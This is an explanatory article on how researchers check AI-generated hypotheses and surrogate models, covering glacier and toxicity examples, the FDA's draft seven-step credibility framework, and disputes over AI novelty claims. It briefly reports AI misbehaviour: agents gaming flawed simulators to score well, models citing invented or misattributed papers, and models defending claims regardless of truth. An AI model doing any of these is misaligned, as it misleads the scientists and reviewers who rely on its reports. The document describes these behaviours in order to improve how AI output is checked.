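# Checking AI-generated hypotheses and surrogate models in scientific research

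## What AI produces in research and why it needs checking

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to suggest things worth testing and to estimate results that would otherwise need a slow calculation or a laboratory. Both uses predate today's chatbots. In 2020 a team at MIT used a machine-learning model to identify halicin as an antibiotic, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the folded shape of a protein, earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The range of systems has since grown. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe "AI scientists", agents built largely on the language models behind chatbots that form hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out research with little human supervision.

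The output of any AI system is at first a claim that nobody has confirmed. How to check it depends on the kind of claim.

### Proposals and predictions

A proposal in research may be a hypothesis, such as an explanation of how a disease spreads, or a candidate, meaning a specific thing to test, such as a drug, a protein sequence, or a crystal structure. Researchers can test whether a hypothesis is true or whether a candidate works, but for a candidate they must first decide how strong an effect counts as working.

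A surrogate model is a learned model that approximates the output of a slower simulator or experiment. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates the speed of an ice sheet from its thickness and the friction beneath it, in place of a full physics simulation. Such estimates are rarely exact, and their errors can vary with conditions, much as a satnav's arrival time may be off by an acceptable two or three minutes on a familiar road but by an hour in heavy snow. Checking a surrogate model therefore means asking how large its errors are, and over what range of conditions, rather than simply whether it is right.

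Errors in AI-generated hypotheses and in surrogate predictions have different consequences. ScienceAlert's *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* reports an argument by the computational biologist Thomas Burger, who separates AI ideas that researchers will later test from synthetic data that they use directly as evidence. A bad drug candidate wastes time and money, but it still has to work in a real experiment before anyone accepts it. An invented feature in data that replace a measurement can be accepted without such a test. The same is true of a surrogate's prediction that replaces a measurement or a simulation, so researchers can check it only by deliberately testing the surrogate.

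Researchers often use AI-generated hypotheses and surrogate models together. For example, a generator might propose ten thousand molecules, and a surrogate might rank them so that a laboratory can choose fifty to make. The surrogate's errors then affect which molecules the laboratory tests. If the surrogate ranks a good molecule too low, the laboratory misses it, because nobody goes back to test the rejects.

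### One turn of the discovery loop

The discovery loop is the cycle of proposing, testing, analysing and proposing again. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) follow this loop through one hard problem, the search for a solid battery electrolyte, the material that carries ions between a battery's electrodes. Before any model runs, people choose what to optimise. Conductivity, stability and ease of manufacture are separate goals, and the system optimises whichever its users pick.

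When a model proposes a new composition, the first check is a review on paper by a scientist with working experience of the subject and its methods, who asks whether the idea makes sense and whether anyone has tried it. The second question is hard to answer because several groups may have screened a family of materials and dropped it without publishing, and a model trained on published papers won't have learned about that work.

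The next step is computer screening, often with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for calculating a material's energy. One calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. A surrogate model may replace it to save time.

Somebody then has to synthesize the material, and one attempt can take months. The result needs interpretation before it counts as evidence, because a high conductivity reading may come from the shape of the sample rather than from the material. The same group then repeats the work with a fresh batch or, better, another group repeats it. A single success is weak evidence because some routes to these materials regularly produce by-products that the published protocol does not mention.

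Finally, whoever holds the budget decides whether the evidence justifies the next, more expensive step, perhaps a working test cell. Either way, the results should go back to the start of the loop, because a measured conductivity that disagrees with the prediction may mean that the assumed mechanism of ion transport is wrong. Bisht and colleagues complain that current systems discard such measurements as noise.

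The question may need checking before all of these. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), retelling a feature in *Nature*, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's hypothesis generator Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system's version of the question, which treated certain clusters of proteins as the drug when they were the target. Overnight the system processed more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded 107 of them without any experiments. The remaining strategy, which was to glue the clusters together where others had tried to dissolve them, was new to the laboratory. When Pertl later repeated the request and specified the time and budget of a doctorate, the system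 returned no viable hypothesis. Two quick checks, one on the question and one on feasibility, therefore changed the outcome before any laboratory work began.

AI systems still rarely complete the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists but calls the full loop "often anecdotal". In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working research systems and classed nine as closed-loop. Physical experiments externally validated the loop in only one of the nine, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO that uses no language model. The sample is weighted heavily towards computing research, where physical experiments are rare, so the count probably understates how often such validation happens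 in biology and chemistry.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who build simulations distinguish between two kinds of checking, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a model or calculation correctly solves the problem it was given. Validation means checking that the output matches the real world closely enough for the intended use. Jakeman and colleagues summarize verification as solving the equations correctly and validation as solving the correct equations.

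The running example is the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The most faithful equations for ice flow take a lot of computing to solve, so modellers often use a simplified set, and the surrogate learns from simulations of that set. To verify the surrogate, researchers compare it with the simulator on cases it was not trained on. To validate it, they use measurements of the glacier. They first adjust the friction under the ice until the model matches measured surface speeds. They then check whether it also reproduces how fast the grounding line, where the ice lifts off the rock and begins to float, has moved in the last decade, which they did not use in the fit.

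A surrogate can match its simulator closely and still be wrong about the real glacier, as some invented figures show. At one point on the glacier, the simulator gives a speed of 300 metres a year, the surrogate gives 303, and satellites measure 360. The surrogate is within 1% of the simulator, which is good verification, but it is 16% below the measured speed. More training on the same simulations will not correct this, because the simulator is wrong by about as much.

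Whether 16% is tolerable depends on what the prediction is for. Jakeman and colleagues treat validation as a judgement that a model is acceptable for a stated purpose, with the required accuracy agreed by the people who will rely on it. They also caution that success against existing measurements only partly supports predictions for conditions that have not been measured. This applies to most interesting uses of such models, including a forecast of the glacier's mass in 2100 from a model tested on the last decade.

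Three further terms describe the data behind any such test.

**Held-out data** are data that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. They show how well a model performs on new cases, but these cases usually resemble the training data, so a good score is not enough to validate the model.

**Data leakage** happens when information about the test reaches the model, during training or in the prompt, and inflates its apparent accuracy. Bisht and colleagues say current scientific benchmarks are vulnerable to it. The mathematicians who ran the First Proof challenge in February 2026 kept its ten research problems unpublished to prevent leakage.

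**Out of distribution** means unlike the data the model was trained on. A model that learned only from recent ice conditions may fail under future ones. Important discoveries also tend to be out of distribution. Bisht and colleagues point out that a statistical model of the literature would probably have discarded the five-fold diffraction pattern that Dan Shechtman saw in 1982. Textbooks said such a pattern was impossible, and the discovery later won him a Nobel Prize.

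### Why checking has become the scarce step

Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) borrows Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. It argues that AI agents have made conjectures plentiful and fairly cheap, while refutations remain expensive and slow because they depend on physical processes and institutions. Cells take time to grow and reactions take time to finish, whether a person or an AI proposed the experiment. The essay calls this the validation bottleneck, using "validation" for every kind of test, including mathematical proof. It holds that the gap between conjecture and refutation is widening in most disciplines.

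Google has an interest in the essay's conclusions because it sells the systems discussed, and the essay is based on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers. In the same month, Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced the general release of AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* is the manual for a commercial version of Co-Scientist. The claim that ideas are now easy to produce is good advertising for systems that produce them, and the essay also recommends that governments fund access to agents as well as laboratories.

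People with no such product to sell, however, say much the same. Cory-Wright, at Imperial College London, argues in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot grow as fast as the number of AI-generated ideas. Bisht and colleagues, at universities in India and Germany, are sceptical of autonomous AI science generally and also put the bottleneck at physical testing. Google, Google DeepMind and a group at MIT surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), the researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The bottleneck looks real but uneven, since more than half did not report a growing backlog. These are also self-reports in a study that Google helped to run.

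If a project takes 24 months and finding the hypothesis takes two of them, a system that finds it in a day shortens the project by about 8%. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month would need almost eleven months to test 108 ideas generated in a single night.

Costs differ greatly between fields. Tomašev and colleagues cite older estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug doubles roughly every nine years, and that bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion. Turning a promising molecule into a drug can take a decade. The cost of reading a human genome, however, has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so tests that are slow now may become faster.

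*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that producing ideas also costs money, because every model call, literature search and simulation has a price, so researchers have to start selecting candidates well before testing them in the lab.

Three approaches could reduce the need for conventional laboratory work, and each helps at the margin. The first is to mine existing records, such as hospital data, but Tomašev and colleagues object that these establish correlations under past conditions and cannot by themselves show causes. The second is simulation, which lets a researcher intervene and observe the result. However, simulators are often crude, and automated agents are good at finding solutions that score well by exploiting a simulator's flaws. Their advice to use simulations as filters, and never as like-for-like replacements for an experiment, seems right. The third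 is to automate the laboratory. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) presents self-driving laboratories, where robots repeat experiments and measurements, as a way to cut time and cost, but says that a person usually still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and would be informative. Because none of these approaches removes the need to choose, *Scaling Science* (2026) treats the central problem as one of allocation: which evidence to gather next and how much to spend on it.

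### Three situations of checking

Checks vary in how much they can settle, as well as in the resources they require. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) presents a mathematical model of systems that generate candidates, check them and learn from the ones that pass. It distinguishes three situations.

In formal mathematics, checking is nearly perfect. A program called a proof assistant accepts every correct proof and rejects every incorrect one within seconds. Fast, reliable checks let a search generate and score huge numbers of candidates, and Zitnik observes that methods that do this have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The remaining weak point is the translation of claims into formal language. Ding and colleagues note that a valid formal proof may prove something subtly different from the claim its author intended.

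Laboratory assays are noisy. They miss some candidates that work and pass some that do not. *NOVA* gives the share of false finds among newly accepted candidates as approximately

δU / (rM + δU)

where M is the share of generated candidates that are valid and new, U the share that are invalid, r the chance that the test passes a valid one, and δ the chance that it passes an invalid one. Take an assay that passes 90% of working candidates and 5% of duds, and run 1,000 candidates through it, none of them already known.

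| Candidates that work | Working ones that pass | Duds that pass | Duds among all passes | δ needed to hold duds to 10% of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 45 | 33% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | about 50 | 85% | 0.1% |

The assay is the same in both rows, but good candidates are rarer in the second, so a positive result that was probably genuine in the first row is probably false in the second. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap, because a system that has already found the easy discoveries moves steadily from the first row towards the second. The problem applies equally to a generator that produces many unlikely candidates. Repeating the test helps a good deal if the errors are independent. A second round would cut the 50 false positives to two or three and keep about eight of the nine working candidates. But if a flaw in the assay caused the false positives,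 repeating the test will reproduce them.

Some claims cannot yet be tested because the experiment would take years or need an instrument that does not exist. Avestimehr and colleagues think autonomous discovery is essentially impossible in these cases and human expertise indispensable. But an expert's opinion is a much weaker check than an experiment. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how far a pass guarantees the truth and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. Formal proof comes first, executable tests second, and physical experiments or simulators third. Expert judgement is sixth, and a model's evaluation of its own work is last.

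A single candidate can be in more than one of these situations at once. Researchers can run a noisy assay now to test whether a molecule binds to its target, but they may need ten years to learn whether it helps patients. A good assay result leaves most of that question open.

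## Setting the standard of proof before the output arrives

The amount of evidence a team needs depends on the decision it has to support. Before seeing any output, the team should therefore write down the question, the model's role in answering it, the consequences of a wrong answer, the result that will count as a pass, and who will judge. The question and the model's role together make up the context of use. The result that counts as a pass is the acceptance criterion, which an output must meet before anyone acts on it.

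A team that picks its pass mark after seeing the results can usually find one that the model meets. Suppose a worthless model has a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure of accuracy. If the team can choose among ten unrelated measures, the chance that the model looks good on at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 5%. Researchers preregister experiments to guard against this problem, publishing the analysis plan before they collect data.

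The purpose also determines which outputs have to be accurate. In Jakeman and colleagues' glacier example, a scientist studying how the ice behaves needs its thickness and speed everywhere, while someone assessing the risk from rising seas needs only the mass of ice lost, but under many emissions scenarios. A surrogate that suits one may be useless to the other. Jakeman and colleagues also want modellers to specify the conditions under which they will fit, test and use a model.

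### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, has proposed a procedure for setting the standard of proof for AI models in advance. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is for companies whose models produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The procedure's seven steps are meant to establish a model's credibility, which the FDA defines as trust, based on evidence, in the model's performance for a particular context of use.

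Step 1 is to define the question, which the FDA illustrates with two invented examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The company now wants a model to identify the participants at low enough risk to go home. Drug B is an injection that comes in multidose vials, and its manufacturer wants an AI camera system to check whether every vial contains the right volume.

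Step 2 is to define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help answer the question. For Drug A there is no other evidence, so the model's output alone determines who goes home. For Drug B, the factory also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the camera system is not the only safeguard.

Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to all the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. Drug A's model rates high on both, so its model risk is high. The consequence is high because a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The consequence is also high for Drug B, because a wrongly filled vial could lead to a medication error. But the batch samples keep the model's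 influence low, so its model risk is medium.

The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence as if the model did not exist, based on how severe and how likely the harm would be. A more accurate model therefore does not lower the consequence rating, and the usual way to reduce model risk is to rely on the model less. The ratings are judgements, and the agency gives no formula for combining them, so two competent teams could disagree about the same model. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating with its staff before they carry out any tests.

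In step 4, the company writes a plan that describes the model, its training data and how the company will test it. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example from a different clinical trial, health system or production batch, and the company has to justify any overlap. Every performance estimate needs a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The FDA may ask for very little about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may want all of this and more, with stricter acceptance criteria.

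In step 5 the company carries out the plan, and in step 6 it reports the results and any deviations. The deviations show readers where the team changed its approach after starting.

Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it is not, the FDA gives the company five options, and simply lowering the pass mark is not one of them. The company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use.

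A passing result can also stop being valid if the model's new inputs are out of distribution, a problem the FDA calls data drift. For models that stay in use, particularly in manufacturing, the FDA recommends that companies keep monitoring them and decide beforehand what will trigger a retest.

### Where the risk rule came from

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the rule in V&V 40, its verification and validation standard for medical device simulations. ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* dates the standard to November 2018. The standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), ties the credibility a model needs to how far a decision relies on it and to the consequences if that decision is wrong. The FDA rates the same two quantities, calling them influence and consequence.

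The FDA credits V&V 40 only for the ideas in its first three steps, and notes that ASME wrote the standard for physics-based models. In *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, Pathmanathan (2024) points out that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against new, well-controlled bench tests. An engineer can put a heart valve in a test rig and compare its behaviour with the simulation, but a company that predicts drug reactions from patient records often has no comparable test.

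According to Jakeman and colleagues, traditional simulation derives its equations from physical laws, whereas machine learning infers relationships from data, and those relationships may not be causal. An engineer can often work out from the equations where a simulation will fail. With a learned model, much more depends on which data were used for training and which for testing. Step 4 of the FDA's framework covers this in detail.

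### What has changed since the draft

The guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the year's drug guidances, shows no final version up to 20 October, and the drug centre's page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still listed the document as a draft in June. The seven steps therefore remain as the agency proposed them in January 2025. Even a final version would contain recommendations, and companies could depart from them if they met the law in another way.

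The agency has received more than 100 comments and held a public workshop in October 2025. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have since left. Tala Fakhouri, the draft's listed contact at the drug centre, told Bilodeau that the leadership of the FDA's AI work was now unclear. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. A final version may also have a different title, because FDA (2026) now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", under an executive order.

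The main addition is a set of ten principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued jointly on 14 January 2026. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) repeats the core of the draft: a clear context of use, and validation and oversight in proportion to model risk. It also calls for expertise in the AI and its field of use throughout a model's life, traceable records of data and analytical decisions, and tests of the complete system, including the people who use it.

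Most of these principles are one or two sentences long. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that they give companies no concrete instructions for showing compliance. EMA says that future guidance will build on the principles and that work on a European guideline has begun. For now, the principles show that the two regulators agree on the approach, but a team that wants a procedure still has to use the American draft.

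### What the documents leave out

The seven steps in the FDA's draft do not apply to drug discovery, such as when a company uses AI to choose a biological target, generate molecules or decide which of them to make. They apply once a model produces evidence for a regulatory decision. EMA's announcement describes the joint principles as covering "early research", but the principles themselves list only nonclinical, clinical, post-marketing and manufacturing phases.

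The exclusion is defensible, since a bad candidate has to pass many tests before it reaches a patient. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the biotechnology lobby group BIO supported it. But the exclusion leaves out most of the work in which AI now proposes hypotheses and candidates, and the FDA has never regulated research on batteries or glaciers. Teams in those areas have to set their own standard. They can borrow the first three steps with little effort, since these amount to a page of writing.

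Neither the draft nor the joint principles gives a numerical pass mark for any use, and the FDA's two examples stop at step 3. A company can therefore learn that its model is high-risk without learning what accuracy would be enough. Commenters found other gaps. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit, asked how the framework would apply to generative AI. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy noted that the examples concern harm to patients, and asked whether the framework also covers harm to the quality of the information behind a decision. In discovery research, the main risk is usually to the quality of that information.

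### One toxicity model, two uses

Suppose a model predicts whether a compound will damage the liver. A team has 500 compounds, of which 100 are toxic, but nobody yet knows which. The model correctly flags 80 of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 100 of the 400 safe ones. It clears the remaining 320, of which 20 are toxic.

The team first uses the model to order the list, so that the laboratory tests the 320 cleared compounds before the 180 flagged ones. About 6% of the cleared compounds are toxic, compared with 20% of the whole list. The laboratory still tests every compound, so the model has little influence on which ones the team accepts, and a mistake wastes some time and materials.

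The rating changes if the money runs out after 320 tests. The team will then have dropped 100 safe compounds based on the model's predictions alone, and one of them might have been the best drug on the list. The consequence is still a lost opportunity rather than an injured patient, but the team should state in the context of use whether the laboratory will test every compound.

If the model is used to order the queue, a sensible acceptance criterion might be that the toxic share at the front is at most half that of the whole list. Suppose the model catches 40 of 50 toxic compounds in held-out data, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its catch rate of about 67% to 89%. If the true rate were 67% and the false-alarm rate were unchanged, about 10% of the cleared compounds would be toxic. That just meets the criterion, so 50 known toxic compounds are enough to justify this use.

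Later the team wants to give one of the cleared compounds to volunteers without the animal study that would normally look for liver damage. The model is the same, but one in 16 of the compounds it cleared (20 of 320) is toxic, and a mistake could now injure somebody. The team needs a much higher catch rate and much better evidence for it. To show with 95% confidence that the model catches at least 95% of toxic compounds, the team would have to test it on 59 toxic compounds without a miss. To show that it catches at least 99%, the team would need 299 without a miss. These compounds must be independent of the training data and chemically similar to the new drug, and the team must know whether they harmed people, not only whether they harmed cells.

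The team could instead take the first of the FDA's options in step 7, which is to add other evidence. Suppose a test on human liver cells catches 80% of the toxic compounds that the model misses, and passes 90% of the safe ones. Of the 320 cleared compounds, 274 would pass both checks, and four of those would be toxic, or about one in 70. This assumes that the model and the cell test make independent mistakes. A compound that becomes toxic only after another organ has altered it could pass both.

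| | Ordering the list | Replacing the animal study with the model alone | Replacing it with the model and other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model influence | Low, if the laboratory tests every compound | High | Low, if the other tests can stop a compound |
| Decision consequence | Low | High | High |
| Model risk | Low | High | Medium |
| Evidence needed | A modest held-out test showing a better order than chance | Hundreds of independent compounds with known effects in people, and a very low miss rate | Tests of each method, and evidence that they do not fail on the same compounds |

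American rules now leave more room for such combinations. In September 2026, the FDA issued a rule that counts computer models as nonclinical tests alongside animal studies, without changing the standard of evidence (FDA, 2026). It takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections lead the agency to withdraw it. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* describes a related draft guidance from March 2026, which covers computer models, cell tests and other alternatives to animal studies. Under that draft, the FDA may consider a method that lacks formal validation as one part of the evidence about a specific toxicity. The agency cautions that accepting a method in one review does not mean general approval, and that animal studies may remain important where toxicity arises from interactions between organs.

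Only the second use falls within the FDA's AI framework. Ranking the list is part of drug discovery, and no regulator will ask about the model at that stage.

### Who checks what

The last thing to settle in advance is who will judge the output. The table shows a typical division of work and how independent each person is of the model's maker.

| Who | What they check | Independent of the model's maker? |
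|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Code, training data, data leakage, accuracy on held-out data | No |
| Domain expert | Whether the question makes sense, the output is plausible and the test data resemble the intended use | Only if recruited from outside the development team |
| Experimentalist | Whether the measurement works, using controls and repeats | Sometimes; often a colleague or collaborator |
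| Statistician | Acceptance criterion, sample size, confidence intervals, departures from the plan | Only if the developer has no say over the analysis |
| Independent laboratory | Whether the result recurs with its own materials and instruments | Yes, unless it has a stake in the result |
| Journal reviewer | Whether the methods and data support the paper's claims | Usually, but relies on the authors' account |
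| Regulator | Whether the evidence is sufficient for the decision | Yes, but works largely from the company's data |

An independent person working from the developer's data is only a partial safeguard. If the developer has mislabelled the test compounds, a statistician from another university will calculate a precise but wrong error rate. An independent laboratory is the only option in the table that normally produces new measurements without the developer's involvement. It is also among the most expensive, so most teams will reserve it for decisions with serious consequences.

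The table is harder to apply when a company buys its model from a vendor, as many do. The company's scientists are then independent of the maker, but they may still want the project to succeed and may be unable to examine the model properly. According to Al-Faruque, BIO told the FDA that drug companies often lack full access to the models they use, and asked for a way to let the agency see a vendor's confidential information without exposing it to others. A team can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing with the vendor on access to the model and its training data before signing the contract.

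Someone has to answer for a decision based on a model, whoever supplied the model. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* describes a warning letter that the FDA sent in April 2026 to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write its product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. Inspectors found gaps in the evidence that its manufacturing process worked reliably. Company representatives reportedly said they had not known about the requirements because the AI had not flagged them. The FDA still held the manufacturer responsible.

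## Reviewing a hypothesis before any experiment

Reviewing a hypothesis before any experiment takes hours or days. The review can show that the hypothesis is vague, already published, inconsistent with existing data or impossible to test, but outside mathematics it can almost never show that the hypothesis is true.

The steps below are in order because each depends on the ones before it. For example, a reviewer cannot search for earlier reports of a claim without knowing exactly what the claim is.

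### Restating the claim so that it could fail

Suppose a language model generates the hypothesis that gut bacteria influence recovery from a stroke. Almost any result would fit this hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which bacteria, what kind of recovery, or whether the influence is good or bad. A reviewer might restate it as a prediction that mice given a certain antibiotic for two weeks before a stroke will have at least 20% more brain damage three days afterwards than untreated mice. A smaller difference in a large enough experiment would refute that prediction.

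Restating a claim can reveal that it is vague or that two people have read it differently. It doesn't catch claims that are precise but false, trivial or already known. Restating can also change the claim. The reviewer added the antibiotics and the 20% figure, so a failed experiment would refute the reviewer's version but not the model's vague original. The team should keep a record of both versions.

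### Tracing each cited fact to its source

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this became much less common in Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, after it was trained to use Google Search. A model without search had cited an invented journal article for a claim about knots. With search, the errors became subtler. In one proof, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" about prime factors that the paper does not contain.

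Besides checking that a reference exists, the reviewer therefore has to open the paper, find the passage or table that supports the claim, and check that it applies under the same conditions as the claim. In the stroke example, a cited mouse study may have used a different antibiotic, or measured weight loss rather than brain damage.

Software can do some of this review. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes automated measures of whether the cited evidence directly supports each claim. Search also helps while a system is still forming its ideas. In Google's Co-Scientist, one agent criticizes the other agents' ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving this agent search tools stopped the system from inventing ideas that seemed new but were implausible.

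Tracing citations catches invented and misquoted evidence. It doesn't detect errors in the cited papers or show which papers the model left out.

### Searching for earlier publication

One earlier paper is enough to show that an idea is not new, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, only nine of the 24 working systems had a stated method for checking novelty.

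Examples from mathematics show how unreliable a failed literature search can be. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" in this database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 model had found published solutions to ten of the open problems. In January 2026, another OpenAI model solved problem 397. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), this problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for school students.

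An earlier answer may use different terms, or its authors may not have realized it was an answer. The solution to another Erdős problem was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. A reviewer should therefore search by mechanism and method as well as by the words of the claim, and then ask specialists. AI search is useful for this, as the ten GPT-5 finds show.

A model can also reproduce an answer from its training data without naming the source. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, call this "subconscious plagiarism". They checked Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs of copying, but admit that the logs cannot rule out a solution picked up during training. Whether a result was already known is therefore a separate question from whether the system worked it out, and two recent disputes depend on this distinction.

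### Two disputes over novelty

Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs) are stretches of DNA that move between bacteria. Biologists study them partly because such transfers can spread antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell, but to enter a new cell it needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Most phages infect only a few bacterial species, so biologists were puzzled that the same islands appear in many species.

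Gottweis and colleagues report that researchers asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs come to exist across bacterial species. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had already found the answer in experiments it had not yet published. Co-Scientist proposed that cf-PICIs use tails from a variety of phages, which matched the group's findings.

New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had also given the system a paper they published in 2023, which showed that cf-PICIs take phage tails to spread. The system still had to suppose that the tails could come from phages of other species. Penadés replied that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together. In the Nature paper, he and his co-authors describe the result as an independent recapitulation of a discovery the laboratory had already made.

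Both sides can be right. Nobody has shown that the final answer was already in print, so the match is a real success at combining published facts. But the system started close to the answer, and the researchers chose a question they knew could be answered. The match is therefore much weaker evidence that Co-Scientist could have found and solved the problem unaided. The drug candidates in the Co-Scientist paper might be better evidence of that, because they went to the laboratory only after the system proposed them. Repeating the request without the 2023 paper would show how much the match depended on it.

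The second dispute began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory, where agents running on its Claude model propose hypotheses and human scientists test them. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before and compared it with the one that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

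Some biologists objected that the company had exaggerated. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd genes next to repeated sequences is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The harder work is finding out what the enzyme does and whether anyone can use it.

A group in Copenhagen raised a different objection. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that the group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, scientists already knew of the pattern but had not published it. The group's account does not establish that its findings reached the 950 agents through training or in their instructions. A literature search cannot settle that because the work was unpublished, but Anthropic's records of what the agents read and what the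 model was trained on might.

As a precaution in cases like these two, a team can save the prompt, the attached papers and the model's training cutoff date before the run, and publish them with the claim afterwards. These details are much harder to reconstruct during a dispute.

### Looking for contrary evidence

A model that has just proposed a hypothesis is likely to supply evidence in its favour. In mathematics, Google DeepMind researchers recommend asking for either a proof or a disproof, because a model asked only for a proof tends to defend the statement whether or not it is true (The Decoder, *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*). A reviewer of the stroke hypothesis could likewise ask for the best evidence that antibiotics make no difference to the damage or reduce it.

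Models can be good at this kind of review when someone asks for it. The same article describes a model that found a serious error human reviewers had missed in a cryptography preprint. Independent experts confirmed the error, and the authors revised their paper.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared hypotheses from 26 language models with those of working scientists. The scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect, and every model proposed them even less often. Two systems that could search the web did little better.

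Searching the literature catches hypotheses that published data already contradict, but it misses unpublished negative results. Suppose 20 laboratories test an effect that does not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one laboratory will see the effect. If only that laboratory publishes, the reviewer will find one paper in favour and none against, because the other 19 results are unpublished. Reviewers should therefore treat the absence of contrary papers as weak support for a hypothesis.

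### Judging mechanism and feasibility

A domain expert can now examine whether the proposed cause could produce the effect. For the stroke hypothesis, the antibiotic must reach the gut and kill certain bacteria, their loss must alter some signal to the immune system, the altered signal must increase inflammation in the brain, and the inflammation must destroy tissue. If each link has an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole chain has about a 41% chance, so the hypothesis can be more likely wrong than right even when every link sounds convincing.

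A reviewer can partly judge whether an experiment is feasible by calculating how many animals it needs. If brain damage varies between mice with a standard deviation of 25% of the average, the laboratory needs about 25 mice in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is 50%, it needs about 100 in each group. A laboratory with room for 40 mice in total could not run the experiment in either case, and would have to look for a larger effect or use a more precise measurement.

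This review catches broken causal chains and experiments that could not give a clear answer. It misses real effects that work through an unknown mechanism, and it depends on the reviewer's judgement.

### How well scientists and models judge ideas

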